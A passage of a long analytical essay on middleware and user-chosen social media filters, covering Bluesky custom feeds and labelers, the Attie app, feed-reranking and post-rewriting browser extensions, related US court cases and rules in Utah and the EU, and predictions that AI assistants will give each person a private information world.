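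AI's ability to read feeds cheaply also changes who needs a middleware company. In the original proposal, a provider had to attract enough people with similar wishes to cover its costs, so everyone who subscribed to the newspaper's filter would have had their feeds filtered the same way. If reading one person's feed costs 80 cents a month, her own assistant can filter it using instructions that nobody else uses. Hogg and colleagues mention only in passing that their arguments may soon apply to AI agents acting for users. These agents may affect shared exposure more than anything else in the debate, because they could replace a few hundred group filters with millions of individual ones.

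### Would anyone use it?

Hogg and colleagues acknowledge that most people rarely change the default settings on social media. They find the strongest demand for outside filters among people who want protection from harassment. Fukuyama also wondered in 2021 whether NewsGuard had so few competitors because few consumers wanted such a service.

Zuckerman and Brickman are more optimistic. In *A Taxonomy of Middleware*, a survey of existing tools, they draw on Brickman (2025) and conclude that middleware already has a growing user base. But many of their examples have little to do with news. Redact, for example, deletes a person's old posts, and Reports+, which has 339,000 ratings in Apple's app store, is advertised as showing Instagram users their "secret admirers". Tournesol is closer to the Stanford idea. Its users compare YouTube videos, and it turns their judgements into recommendations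 for the whole community. People who follow those recommendations could end up with more in common.

Zuckerman also thinks a tool can matter even with few users, because a platform can learn from it what to do differently. His lab released Gobo, a feed that told people why they were seeing each post, and Facebook added a similar feature within a month. He doubts Facebook copied Gobo, but suspects that seeing it in use may have settled an argument inside the company.

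Zuckerman made a more modest case at a meeting of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which Tyler (2026) describes in *A Conversation on Middleware and User Control*. He called middleware "a partial, incomplete, imperfect solution" but said it could help build support for wider reform. He cited the weekly screen-time reports on smartphones as a sign that people will think about their habits when prompted. The law professor Olivier Sylvain disagreed, arguing that platforms know far more about their users than users know about them, and exploit the difference. Asking users to fix this, he said, "doubles down on the problem we have now". He has a point about people who never open the settings, since their feeds will stay the same however good the alternatives are.

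If middleware became popular, a few providers might take over. Hogg and colleagues warn that the winners could be those with the most addictive features and the highest revenue per customer, which would reproduce the faults of the existing market. Three large providers would still leave people with much more shared exposure than three thousand small ones, though they would also hold much of the power that the Stanford group wanted to spread out. Low uptake would also preserve shared exposure, since people who keep the default feed would still see whatever it shows them in common.

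The original plan depended on Facebook, Google and Twitter cooperating, whether by choice or because they were forced to. By 2024, open networks such as Bluesky allowed outside filters by design, and some contributors to the 2024 report argue in Just Security that middleware could also spread through them.

### Echo chambers by choice

Three of the four responses in the *Journal of Democracy* argue that middleware would not stop hate speech and conspiracy theories and might make them worse. In one of the three, Robert Faris and Joan Donovan (2021) support giving users more control but think Fukuyama defines the problem too narrowly.

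Fukuyama told ProMarket that many people had objected that followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory would simply get a QAnon filter, and he agreed that this was likely. He defended the proposal on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that people in a free society may say and hear false things and that neither a government nor a private company should have the power to stop them. He wanted to end the platforms' ability to spread such material to tens of millions of people who had not asked for it, and hoped that conspiracy theories would then stay in "a very small dark corner of the internet".

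The principle is reasonable, but the hope is hard to reconcile with the lighter version of middleware that he adopted a few months later. If the platform still ranks posts, it can still spread a conspiracy theory to everyone who has not subscribed to a filter, and believers could choose a service that endorses the theory. Only the heavier version, in which providers take over the ranking, would remove the amplification he objected to.

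Hogg and colleagues treat fragmentation as the most common criticism of middleware and give it more room than Fukuyama did. They fear it could erode the shared information that democratic debate needs. One of their examples is fact-checking. A platform's label on a false post reaches everyone who sees the post, but a middleware label reaches only subscribers, and trust in fact-checkers divides along party lines. They cite a study by Cameron Martel and David Rand (2024), which found that warning labels work even on people who distrust fact-checkers. Those people would be among the least likely to subscribe. A subscriber-only label is also worse for common knowledge, because a reader can't assume others have seen it.

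Zuckerman and Brickman worry much less. They write that in most cases one person's use of middleware neither helps nor harms other users. To judge a tool, they list everyone it affects and ask who gains and who loses. Block Party did well by that test because only harassers lost. Grayjay, an app that shows YouTube videos without the adverts, did badly because it deprives video creators of income. The method works for direct effects like these, but it can miss small losses spread over many people. If the nurse filters out council news, her neighbour has one fewer person to talk to about the libraries. That loss hardly matters on its own, but it could matter a good deal if half the city filtered out the same news.

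By the time of the Knight Institute meeting, the debate was again about power. In Tyler's account, the speakers discussed who should control what people see and whether users or platforms have to change, but said little about what people would still have in common.

The most concrete proposal on fragmentation is still from 2024, when Hogg and colleagues suggested measuring whether each middleware service promotes "bridging" content, which connects people across political divides, or content that drives them apart. Services with good scores could receive a larger share of advertising revenue, and users who chose one with a bad score would get a warning. A service that kept scoring badly could lose its certification and be shut out of some platforms. Hogg and colleagues admit that it is unclear who should set the standard, and they suggest public deliberation for the most disputed questions.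 Whoever set it would be deciding centrally which filters people may choose, and the Stanford group had proposed middleware to avoid such central decisions.

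## Bluesky: feeds and moderation chosen by the user

Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has let anyone build a feed since 2023 and run a moderation service since March 2024. It is the first large trial of middleware, and it lets outsiders rank posts, a heavier version that Fukuyama thought was politically unachievable. Tens of thousands of people have built feeds. Far fewer seem to use them, and some of the most popular feeds now show each reader different posts.

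### How a post reaches a reader

Bluesky runs on the AT Protocol, a set of open rules that divides the work of a social network among separate programs. *Looking AT the Blue Skies of Bluesky* (Balduf, Tyson and colleagues, 2024) describes these programs. Suppose the nurse's neighbour in Leeds posts that the council lied about the library budget.

1. The neighbour's personal data server stores the post. Each account has one such server, and its owner can move to another without losing any followers.
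2. A relay collects new posts from all the servers it knows and combines them into one public stream, called the firehose.
3. Labelers read the stream. A labeler is a service that attaches labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts or accounts, which its subscribers can use to hide or flag them.
4. Feed generators, the programs behind custom feeds, read the same stream and pick posts by their own rules. When the nurse opens a custom feed about Leeds, its generator sends back an ordered list of posts, as addresses without any text.
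5. A central index called the AppView looks up the posts on the list and checks their labels against the nurse's settings. Her app then shows her what is left.

The nurse decides which feeds to follow and which outside labelers to subscribe to. For most labels, she can also choose to ignore the label, see a warning or hide the post. These settings are private.

The neighbour's post is public, so the feed generator can read it without anyone's permission. This avoids Keller's problem of friends who never agreed to share their data, but only because Bluesky has had no private posts. According to 葉 (2026), in *Bluesky推AI開發工具Attie 簡化網站遊戲創作*, the company is now testing support for private data, so the problem could come back.

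In 2024 Bluesky ran the only AppView and the default relay, which gave it considerable control over the network. By mid-2025 other people were running public relays and compatible AppViews, according to the newsletter *Bluesky Report*. Most people still depend on the company's versions. In 2024, 98.9% of account names were the kind Bluesky provides by default.

### What Bluesky still decides for everyone

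Every user of the Bluesky app is subscribed to the company's own labeler and cannot unsubscribe. Users can change how the app treats many of its labels, such as the one for rudeness, but they cannot override a few others. A "takedown" label removes a post or account from Bluesky's systems, and a "hide" label conceals a post with no option to click through.

Bluesky also runs separate labelers for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to comply with local law. They apply to anyone who connects from those countries, and users can't adjust them. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) found that only the German, Turkish and Brazilian labelers had issued any labels, 115 in all. Though few, these labels mean that two people with identical settings can see different posts because of where they are.

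Because Bluesky publishes its labels, Singh and colleagues could also audit the main service. They recovered 10.7 million labels that it put on posts in 2025, about nine in ten of them for pornography, other sexual content or nudity. The service took a median of 7.1 seconds to apply the pornography label, which implies automation, and a median of 8.4 days to apply the label for rudeness, which probably involved people.

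To check accuracy, the researchers read 1,000 labelled posts and agreed that 83.7% of them were harmful. They then read 1,000 random posts and flagged 4.5 times as many as Bluesky had, which suggests that the service catches about 22% of harmful posts. The 22% estimate is rougher because a random thousand posts contains few labelled ones. The paper's own authors also judged both samples. Still, the service seems to miss a lot, so a user who wants a stricter filter than the default has a practical reason to look for an outside labeler.

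Balduf and colleagues found 62 labelers in 2024, of which 36 had issued at least one label. The busiest outside labeler marked images that lacked a text description for blind users, and it had issued six times as many labels as the next four combined. Those four marked screenshots, animated GIFs, AI-generated images and spoilers for the game *Final Fantasy XIV*. Few labelers dealt with hate speech or false news, and most outside labelers did not offer what the Stanford group had imagined, such as fact-checking by competing newspapers. The market was then only weeks old and has surely grown since.

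### The people who build custom feeds

Feeds have attracted many more builders than labelers have. For *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice*, Zhou, Wang and Zhang (2026) interviewed 24 people who had created custom feeds and two developers of feed-building tools. In January 2026 they also collected data on every custom feed they could find, along with up to 500 recent posts from each. The data covered 88,302 feeds by 41,955 creators, most of whom had made only one.

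Nearly all the interviewees' feeds worked by matching keywords. A feed about Leeds might take any post that contains "Leeds" and either "council" or "library". It would miss a post about "the cuts at City Hall", and could pick up one about the library at Leeds Castle in Kent. Some creators also limit their feeds to a list of approved accounts. Zhou and colleagues tried to use a language model to classify the rules of all 88,302 feeds but could not get meaningful results, so the evidence that keywords dominate comes from the interviews and earlier studies.

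Of the 24 creators, 21 used outside tools such as SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator, so they didn't have to run a server. Some still did not understand the matching rules they had written and avoided changing them. In 2024, SkyFeed hosted about 86% of all feeds, according to Balduf and colleagues, so a system designed to distribute power had come to rely heavily on one free tool.

Running a feed can be hard work. Spammers add popular hashtags to posts that sell things, and creators respond with lists of blocked accounts and words. One woman who runs a feed for fans of a video game had sent thousands of messages to promote it. Creators get little feedback and hardly any money. The best-paid example is a large news feed whose owner made between $2,000 and $3,000 in a year from adverts and gave about half of it away. The developer of one tool that hosts thousands of feeds said donations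 no longer covered its server costs.

When a creator loses interest, the feed usually keeps running on its old rules. Many creators intend this from the start and call it "set it and forget it". In 67.5% of the feeds, none of the recent posts came from the creator. Other feeds are inactive. In 2024, 9.4% of feeds had never shown a post and another 21.8% had shown none for a month.

A neglected feed can also change its subject or its owner. One creator turned a joke feed into a feed about trans rights overnight, while dozens of people still had it pinned in their apps. Another worried that someone with an agenda could buy a feed from its creator and "no one would ever know". Most feeds do not publish their rules, so subscribers can only tell from the posts whether anything has changed. Fukuyama wanted a federal agency to oversee middleware companies, but hobbyists who run feeds have no such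 oversight, even when they have 10,000 subscribers.

### How many people leave the default feed

Bluesky does not publish who has pinned or opened a feed, so outsiders have to estimate a feed's use from the number of people who have liked the feed itself. Zhou and colleagues counted 1.32 million such likes across all feeds. Because one account can like several feeds, those likes came from at most about 4% of the 33 million accounts in their data.

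Likes understate use, since a person can read a feed for years without liking it. The creator of one popular feed told Zhou and colleagues that during major events it had to serve a million people at once. In *Bluesky Custom Feeds*, the company behind Graze advertises 12 million users for its 6,500 feeds, but that is a marketing figure and may include anyone who ever opened one. Quelle and Bovet (2025) studied five million users up to May 2024 and concluded in *Bluesky* that people had created many feeds but that uptake was limited.

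Attention is spread very unequally among the feeds. About 44% had no likes. Of the rest, 77% had ten or fewer, and the median was three likes. The most popular feed had 50,757 likes, and 121 feeds had more than 1,000. For 79% of all feeds, nobody who had liked the feed had also liked any of its recent posts.

One reason is that Bluesky doesn't promote custom feeds to new users. Several creators complained that newcomers don't know the feeds exist, and one said that the app's list of suggested feeds had hardly changed in two years. Bluesky's own Discover feed also had an advantage in quality, because for years only the company could see what people clicked on and scrolled past. It recently began sharing some of this data with feed developers.

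### Attie

In March 2026 Bluesky announced Attie, an app that builds a feed from a description in ordinary language. Jay Graber, who had stepped down as chief executive to work on it, led the team. Attie runs on Anthropic's model Claude, and people log in with their Bluesky accounts, according to The Next Web's *Bluesky's new Attie app uses AI to give you full control* (2026). One suggested request is "Show me electronic music and experimental sound from people in my network".

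Attie writes the rules for a feed from the user's description. With SkyFeed, the nurse would have to think of the right keywords herself and notice when they picked up posts about Leeds Castle. Engadget's *Bluesky's next product is an AI assistant* quotes Graber as saying that "the coding agent builds the feed you described". Attie can also infer the nurse's interests from her public activity across the network. At launch, people could read these feeds only in Attie, but Bluesky planned to make them available in its main app and others, according to heise online's *Bluesky introduces AI assistant "Attie" for custom social feeds*.

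Tools such as Graze already let people build feeds without writing code, so Ben Werdmuller, in *Bluesky leans into AI with Attie, an app for building custom feeds*, sees Attie's advance as accessibility more than AI. This seems right, but making feeds easier to build could change what people build. A creator who spends weeks on a feed wants other people to read it, while someone who gets one in a minute doesn't need other readers, or most of the promotion and moderation that Zhou's interviewees described.

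Bluesky's users disliked Attie from the start. Within a day its account was the second most blocked on the network, after that of US Vice President JD Vance. By 31 March, 142,695 people had blocked it and 2,259 had followed it, according to MediaCat's *Bluesky trials agentic social app*. Hostility to generative AI probably explains much of this, since the network has many artists and some of its art feeds ban AI-generated images. The blocking is weaker evidence about attitudes to personal filters, because people who block an AI product's account may still want more control over their feeds.

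Developers had other complaints. Trezy, who was at the launch, objected in *The Marshmallow Test* that Bluesky praised outside projects such as Graze's feed builder and then showed it was willing to compete with them. In October, a developer who works on AI tools and likes what AI makes possible wrote in half baked's *thoughts on attie* (2026) that Attie was badly made and "the wrong product".

Attie has since moved away from feeds. In July it gained Quests, a research mode that answers open questions about the network, such as which topics are trending or who is influential in a field, according to Global Dating Insights' *Bluesky Expands AI Assistant Attie with Research Feature*. In October Bluesky added tools for making small games, polls and websites, according to Mitchell's *Bluesky's Attie AI Now Lets Anyone Build Games and Sites* (2026). Users can now also connect their own AI model.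 The company preferred to advertise the October version on X rather than to its own users, according to heise online's *Bluesky bohrt KI-Tool „Attie" auf* (2026). In September Attie was still in beta and separate from the main app, and it is unclear how many feeds people have made with it.

TechRound presented Attie as a rival to Grok, the AI assistant on X, but the important difference between them is who runs the ranking. On X, Threads or Instagram, a plain-language request can only instruct the platform's own system. The company decides which posts are available and how to weigh the request against its other aims, such as keeping people on the app. A feed on the AT Protocol can draw on every public post, and an owner who dislikes the result can switch to another builder without leaving the network. But Attie is also Bluesky's product, so anyone who uses it without changing the model relies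 on both Bluesky and the model's developer to decide how to interpret a request.

### Shared feeds and private ones

An ordinary keyword feed such as the Leeds feed shows the same posts in the same order to everyone who opens it at the same moment, so in this respect it is closer to a specialist magazine than to the Daily Me. Its readers have shared exposure and can guess what the others have seen. Two of the three interviewees whose feeds had more than 10,000 likes ran news feeds, one of them limited to a list of verified news organisations. The interviewees are not a random sample, but the likes show that some people with a free choice of feeds will choose a general news feed they share with many others.

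The most popular feeds, however, are trending toward personalisation. Personalised feeds were only 0.09% of all feeds in 2024, but they were already among the most popular. As Zhou and colleagues were finishing their paper in 2026, a personalised feed called For You became the most liked custom feed on Bluesky. Thousands of people now use its algorithm but see different posts.

MySky, another personalised feed, had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*. Its designers include Jonathan Stray, a co-author of the 2024 middleware report by Hogg and colleagues. Users can see and change each stage of the ranking in a settings panel. By default, MySky gives equal weight to how likely a user is to respond to a post and how constructive the post is, judged by qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity or respect. Stray writes that an earlier experiment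 showed that such feeds reduce affective polarisation. But users can give constructiveness less weight, and a planned feature will let them describe their ideal feed in their own words. Running the system costs thousands of dollars a month, which helps explain why hobbyists mostly build keyword feeds.

Bluesky users share some popular feeds, and a large number of feeds have almost no readers. These facts don't show how much any two users see in common. Someone who adds a gardening feed may still read Discover every morning, and so lose little of what she shared with other users. Measuring the overlap would require a record of what each person saw, which none of these studies had.

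Bluesky's political makeup makes the question even harder to answer. Quelle and Bovet found that its users mostly shared links to centre-left news sources, with no sign of a split between left and right. If most people on a network already read similar news, their feeds could overlap a good deal however they were built, and the same tools might divide a more politically mixed population much further. Quelle and Bovet did find two distinct clusters of users on the war between Israel and Hamas, each connected mostly to its own side.

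Many of the people who joined Bluesky had left X. Some have now gone back, according to 葉. For political news, the choice between the two networks may well separate people more than their choice of custom feeds does.

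## Filters that run in the user's browser, and the law on them

Bluesky invites outsiders to rank its posts. Facebook, X and Reddit do not, but they have to send posts to a user's computer to display them, and a browser extension (a small program added to a browser, such as an ad blocker) can change the posts before the user reads them. Technically, this doesn't require the platform's permission. Researchers have used extensions to reorder feeds and to rewrite individual posts. American courts have only partly settled whether anyone can offer such tools to the public without legal risk.

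### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested whether hostile political posts on X make people dislike the other party. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method at length.

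X sends posts in batches of about 35. The extension passed each batch to the researchers' server, where a small classifier picked out the political posts. GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, then checked each of these for eight things:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to working across party lines
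- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

A post got one point for each, and the researchers moved only posts that scored four or more. An angry post about a tax plan would probably score below four. A post that called the other party's voters traitors who deserve a beating, and told readers never to work with or live near them, would probably score at least four.

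The study consisted of two parallel experiments in the summer of 2024. Each participant was randomly assigned to one of them, and then to either an altered or an unaltered feed. The 1,256 people who finished were American adults who used X on a computer and had at least some politics in their feeds. Two thirds were Democrats and the rest Republicans. They used their ordinary feeds for three days, and then the treatment groups used altered feeds for a week.

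In the first experiment, with 727 people, the server moved each hostile post down by ten times its position multiplied by its score. A post in third place with a score of four fell 120 places, more than the 94 posts the median participant scrolled through in a day. The treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts than the control group. In the second experiment, with 529 people, the server inserted hostile posts that X had recommended to other participants with the same politics, and exposure to hostile posts rose by 23%.

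Afterwards, participants rated their feelings towards the other party's supporters from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Those who had seen fewer hostile posts gave ratings 2.11 points warmer than their control group, while those who had seen more gave ratings 2.48 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each shift equals at least three years of the long-run rise in American affective polarisation. The 95% confidence intervals run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so either effect could be close to zero, although the two went in opposite directions, as predicted, which is reassuring. The final survey came the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the effects lasted.

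The 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources found no such effect. This may be because it reduced all posts from a user's own side, whereas Piccardi's team nearly eliminated hostile posts and left most posts alone.

Most participants (74%) reported that the extension made no difference to their experience of X. Chenyan Jia, a co-author, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. Because the researchers, not the users, chose the filter's aim, the experiment is good evidence of what a filter can do to its user but not of what users would ask for. People who enjoy attacks on the other party could give their own filters the second experiment's rule and end up more hostile.

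*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) was a larger study and found a smaller effect. For up to six months around the 2024 election, 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X got either the platforms' usual ranking or one of five alternatives. One moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down, and another added news from 95 credible outlets, matched to the user's interests. Taken together, the five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points out of 100.

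The Facebook experiment on like-minded sources could rule out only effects more than four times as large as 0.027 standard deviations, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Stray and colleagues expect a bigger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would adapt their posts to it. They found no effect on knowledge of the news, even though one of the five rankings was designed to increase it.

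Neither team measured how much any two people's feeds overlapped. These filters applied the same rule to many people, so they would tend to push the same kind of post out of everyone's feed, unlike filters that follow each user's own instructions.

### Repainting a post

*What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression* (Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) presents DIY-MOD (for do-it-yourself moderation), a browser extension that works on Reddit. The user describes what she finds harmful, and the software alters that part of a post instead of hiding the whole post.

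The idea came from interviews with 12 people who found ordinary content distressing. One had a phobia of jewellery, and another could not bear pregnancy announcements after a miscarriage. A man the researchers call Rex was recovering from binge-eating disorder. He wanted to see his friends online, but they kept posing with plates of food, and he had blocked several of them.

In the paper's worked example, Rex tells the extension that pictures of food trigger cravings. He sets the filter to high sensitivity, for images only, with no end date. He then opens Reddit, where a post celebrating a community event includes a photo of people around a table full of food. The extension intercepts the post before the browser displays it and sends the text and image to a server. The language model GPT-4o then classifies the photo as a match for Rex's filter and predicts which alterations would suit him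 best. About ten are available for images, including a blur, a black box, a warning, an impressionist painting and removal of the food.

The server makes the three most promising versions, using Google's Gemini model for the more elaborate edits. GPT-4o scores each version on how natural it looks, how much of the original meaning it keeps and how safe it is likely to feel to Rex. It subtracts points for bad taste, such as a war photo redrawn as a cute cartoon. The highest-scoring version shows the same people at the same table without the food. A small badge marks the post as modified by DIY-MOD, and everyone else on Reddit still sees the original. The first batch of 25 posts takes 5 to 15 seconds.

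In the first user study, 15 people set up filters and browsed their own Reddit feeds for about an hour while describing their reactions. They said they felt more in control, and that the badges were essential to their trust in the system. Their filters covered phobias, trauma, television spoilers and discussions of student loans. Some worried that they were building their own echo chamber. One found the occasional failure useful, because total control is "not how the real world works". Some saw no matching posts until they looked for them.

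In the second study, twelve of the same people compared two altered versions of each of 10 to 15 posts. One version was the system's first choice and the other came from its next four. People preferred the first choice 63% of the time for images and 79% for text, where chance would give 50%. Blurring often failed because it made people curious about what was underneath. Preferences also depended on how useful the post was. One person wanted a random photo of animal cruelty blacked out completely, but preferred a painted version when the photo belonged to a news story she was following.

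These are small studies, without a control group, of people who had a strong reason to want the tool. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh themselves also checked a sample of edits. All the text edits and about 89% of the image edits had worked, but in about 7% of altered images the tool had obscured something that did not match the user's filter.

### Two versions of one post

When a filter hides a whole post, two people can find out that one of them has not seen it. This is harder when a filter hides only part of a post. Rex and a friend will each say he has seen the photo from the community event, and both have seen the faces and the occasion, but only one has seen the food. A researcher who counted the posts they had both seen would record a complete overlap.

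The badge helps Rex, but his friend and the person who posted the photo can't know that he saw a different one. This weakens common knowledge in particular. Today, someone who reads a public post can assume that other readers saw the same words and pictures. If many people used filters like DIY-MOD, readers could no longer safely assume this, even about posts that most filters had left unaltered.

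Still, Rex's alternative was to block his friends, and the woman who had miscarried stayed offline for months. People like them share more with others by seeing an altered post than by seeing none. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh make this argument against the charge that their tool creates filter bubbles. It is convincing for phobias and trauma, where the altered part is usually incidental to the post.

It is less convincing for politics. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh suggest that similar software could soften hostile political language so that people on the other side would be willing to read it. Suppose a filter changes the Leeds neighbour's post from "the council lied about the library budget" to "the council's budget figures were wrong". The new version is calmer, but it leaves out the accusation of lying, which was the neighbour's main point. If the nurse repeats what she read, she will misreport him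 without knowing it. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh ask when reframing becomes misrepresentation, but leave the answer to future work.

A user can export her DIY-MOD filter as a file and share it with others. If a support group adopted one filter, its members would have agreed on what to alter, but the software could still alter content differently for different members. Participants liked the idea of sharing filters with family and close friends, but some thought their filters were too personal to share more widely.

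### Unfollow Everything

Louis Barclay, a British developer, made a browser extension called Unfollow Everything that automatically unfollowed all of a user's friends, groups and pages on Facebook. This left the user's feed almost empty without removing any friends. In 2021 Facebook sent Barclay a cease-and-desist letter, and he took the tool down rather than risk a lawsuit, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet*.

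Ethan Zuckerman, whose lab built the Gobo feed, wanted to release a new version that would also let users donate data to a study of how the change affected them. Fearing a similar letter, he sued Meta first, in May 2024. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, he mainly asked the court to declare that Section 230 protected him from civil liability. Failing that, he wanted it to declare that the tool broke neither Meta's terms of service nor two anti-hacking laws, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and its Californian counterpart.

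Section 230, a 1996 US law best known for protecting platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, also protects those who give people "the technical means to restrict access" to material they consider objectionable. Zuckerman argued that his extension was such a means because it would let users keep unwanted posts out of their feeds. Zuckerman and Brickman also point to the law's opening statement of policy, which favours technologies that "maximize user control" over the information people receive.

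The argument fits a filter for harassment or violence well, but Unfollow Everything less well. A person who unfollows everyone has not objected to anything in particular, and a court might hesitate to call a friend's holiday photos objectionable. If the user decides what is objectionable, though, as Zuckerman's side argued, neither point should matter.

On 22 November 2024 Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley dismissed the suit without reaching the question, because the extension did not yet exist. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Beats Immunity Suit From Maker of Facebook ‘Unfollow’ Tool* quotes her explanation that any ruling would depend on guesses about what the extension would do and which of Meta's terms would apply to it. The law professor Eric Goldman had predicted a procedural dismissal when Zuckerman filed the suit, and he writes in *Attempt to Weaponize Section 230(c)(2)(B) Fails on Ripeness Grounds*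 that he doubts this one will end the matter.

The dismissal was without prejudice, so Zuckerman can sue again. Zuckerman and Brickman report that the court invited him to return with working code, but that Meta has taken many steps that make such code difficult to write. The Knight Institute now lists the case as concluded. No court has decided whether Section 230 protects a tool like this, and a letter from Meta's lawyers can still stop a developer who can't afford a lawsuit.

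### Amazon and Perplexity

A dispute about shopping has settled more of the law. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant can find and buy products. Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and to stay on the public parts of its site. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), Amazon complained that Comet worked inside customers' accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, so Amazon could not tell it from a person. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the same two anti-hacking laws that worried Zuckerman.

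Amazon had a strong precedent in Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in that case that a platform can revoke an outside company's access even if users have given the company their passwords. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that a company breaks the federal law if it keeps accessing the platform after a cease-and-desist letter. On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of Amazon accounts, but the appeals court suspended the order about a week later.

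On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. The court said it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers", not Perplexity, as quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case, considers this correct both legally and technically, because users operate the tool. On 18 August Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case. On 10 September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

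The reasoning should help the makers of feed filters. An extension that reorders posts works on a page the user has opened in her own browser, from her own account. Even when it sends posts to a server for scoring, as both research extensions did, the server gets them from her browser and never contacts X or Reddit. If the maker of a shopping agent does not access Amazon, it is hard to see how the maker of a passive filter accesses X.

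But the ruling is narrow, as Yona notes in an article for the legal website FindLaw. It concerns a preliminary order, so the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its anti-hacking claims on the facts so far. Courts outside the western states don't have to follow it. The ruling also doesn't address contracts, and The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents* suggests that companies may now rely more on their terms of service. The Ninth Circuit's answer on the two anti-hacking laws favours Zuckerman, but his questions about Section 230 and Meta's terms are still open.

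### Rules in Utah and the European Union

Legislators can also require platforms to offer choice, though the laws passed so far do little for outside filters. Utah's Digital Choice Act, passed in 2025, takes effect on 1 July 2026. It requires social media companies to let users take their data, including their connections to other people, to a competing service, and to maintain an interface through which the services can keep sharing it. This could make it easier to leave Facebook for a network with better filters, but the act does not require Facebook to let an outside company rank its feed.

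The European Union's Digital Services Act deals with ranking more directly. Platforms must explain the main criteria their recommender systems use. Since August 2023, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have also had to offer a version of each system that does not rely on profiling. In a case brought by the Dutch group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta in October 2025 to make this option easier to find and to stop its apps from reverting to the profiled feed.

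Europeans can therefore turn off a platform's personalisation, but the act gives them no right to replace it with their own. The platform still designs both the personalised feed and the alternative. People who turn off profiling may still see different feeds, since a platform can show each person posts from the accounts they follow.

### What developers can build and safely release

Most of the filters in this debate are technically possible, but their legal status varies considerably. The table shows their status in the United States in late 2026.

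| Type of filter | Does it work? | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| Custom feed on an open network such as Bluesky | Yes, by design | Safe, because the network invites it |
| Extension that reorders or rewrites posts on the user's screen | Yes, in a computer's browser | Anti-hacking claims look weak in the western states; contract claims are untested |
| Extension or agent that acts inside the user's account | Yes, unless the platform obstructs it | The Perplexity ruling helps, but Section 230 and contract questions are open |
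| Outside company that logs in from its own servers with the user's password | Yes, unless the platform blocks it | Probably unlawful in the western states once the platform has objected |

Users face less risk from lawsuits than developers do, but a platform could close their accounts for breaking its terms. Germany has been friendlier to developers. Zuckerman and Brickman note that courts there have widely allowed ad blockers over the objections of publishers such as Axel Springer. But in 2025 Germany's highest civil court reopened a separate copyright claim by Axel Springer.

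Extensions of this kind also have considerable technical limits. They do not reach the platforms' phone apps, which Stray and colleagues give as one reason their effects may have been small. A platform can also break an extension overnight by changing its code. Rewriting posts takes much more computation than reading them. DIY-MOD can need 50 to 250 calls to an AI model for a batch of 25 posts, so a Facebook feed of 267 posts a day might need between about 500 and 2,700 calls. Rashed and Jahanbakhsh point out that a platform could do the same work faster and more cheaply, but it would then control the filter.

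An assistant that writes a briefing from public web pages avoids most of these obstacles. It works on a phone and needs no access to anyone's account, and even Amazon's terms allow AI agents to read public pages if they identify themselves. Publishers may still object on copyright grounds, but a company that wants to offer personal filters can currently build a briefing that replaces the feed more easily than it can alter the feed itself.

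## The prediction that each person will live in a private information world

If an AI assistant writes a separate briefing for each person, each person could read text that no one else sees. The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu predicted this in December 2024 in the *Scientific American* article "AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show." Advait Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, has since gone further and imagined people who no longer mean the same things by the same words. These predictions depend on several assumptions, some much weaker than others.

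### A separate article for each reader

Bergstrom and Ogbunu start from personalised alignment, which means adapting an AI model's behaviour to each user's values and preferences. Such a model would learn what a user knows, likes and values, then find information and rewrite it to suit her. Their example is a fan of the Ohio State football team. Once a model can write articles about the team for almost nothing, there is no reason to give two fans the same one. No two people, even two Ohio State fans, would then have exactly the same picture of college football.

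Pariser also described each person as alone in a filter bubble, but other people read the same articles. Members of an echo chamber have some common ground because they can quote the same articles to one another. Bergstrom and Ogbunu expect people to lose even this common ground.

They say this would happen even in a "best-case scenario" in which the assistant serves only its user. They also worry that companies will use assistants to sell things and hold people's attention, for example with adverts disguised as information or conspiracy theories about a rival team. A subscription might remove the motive for this, but an honest assistant could still write a different article for everyone.

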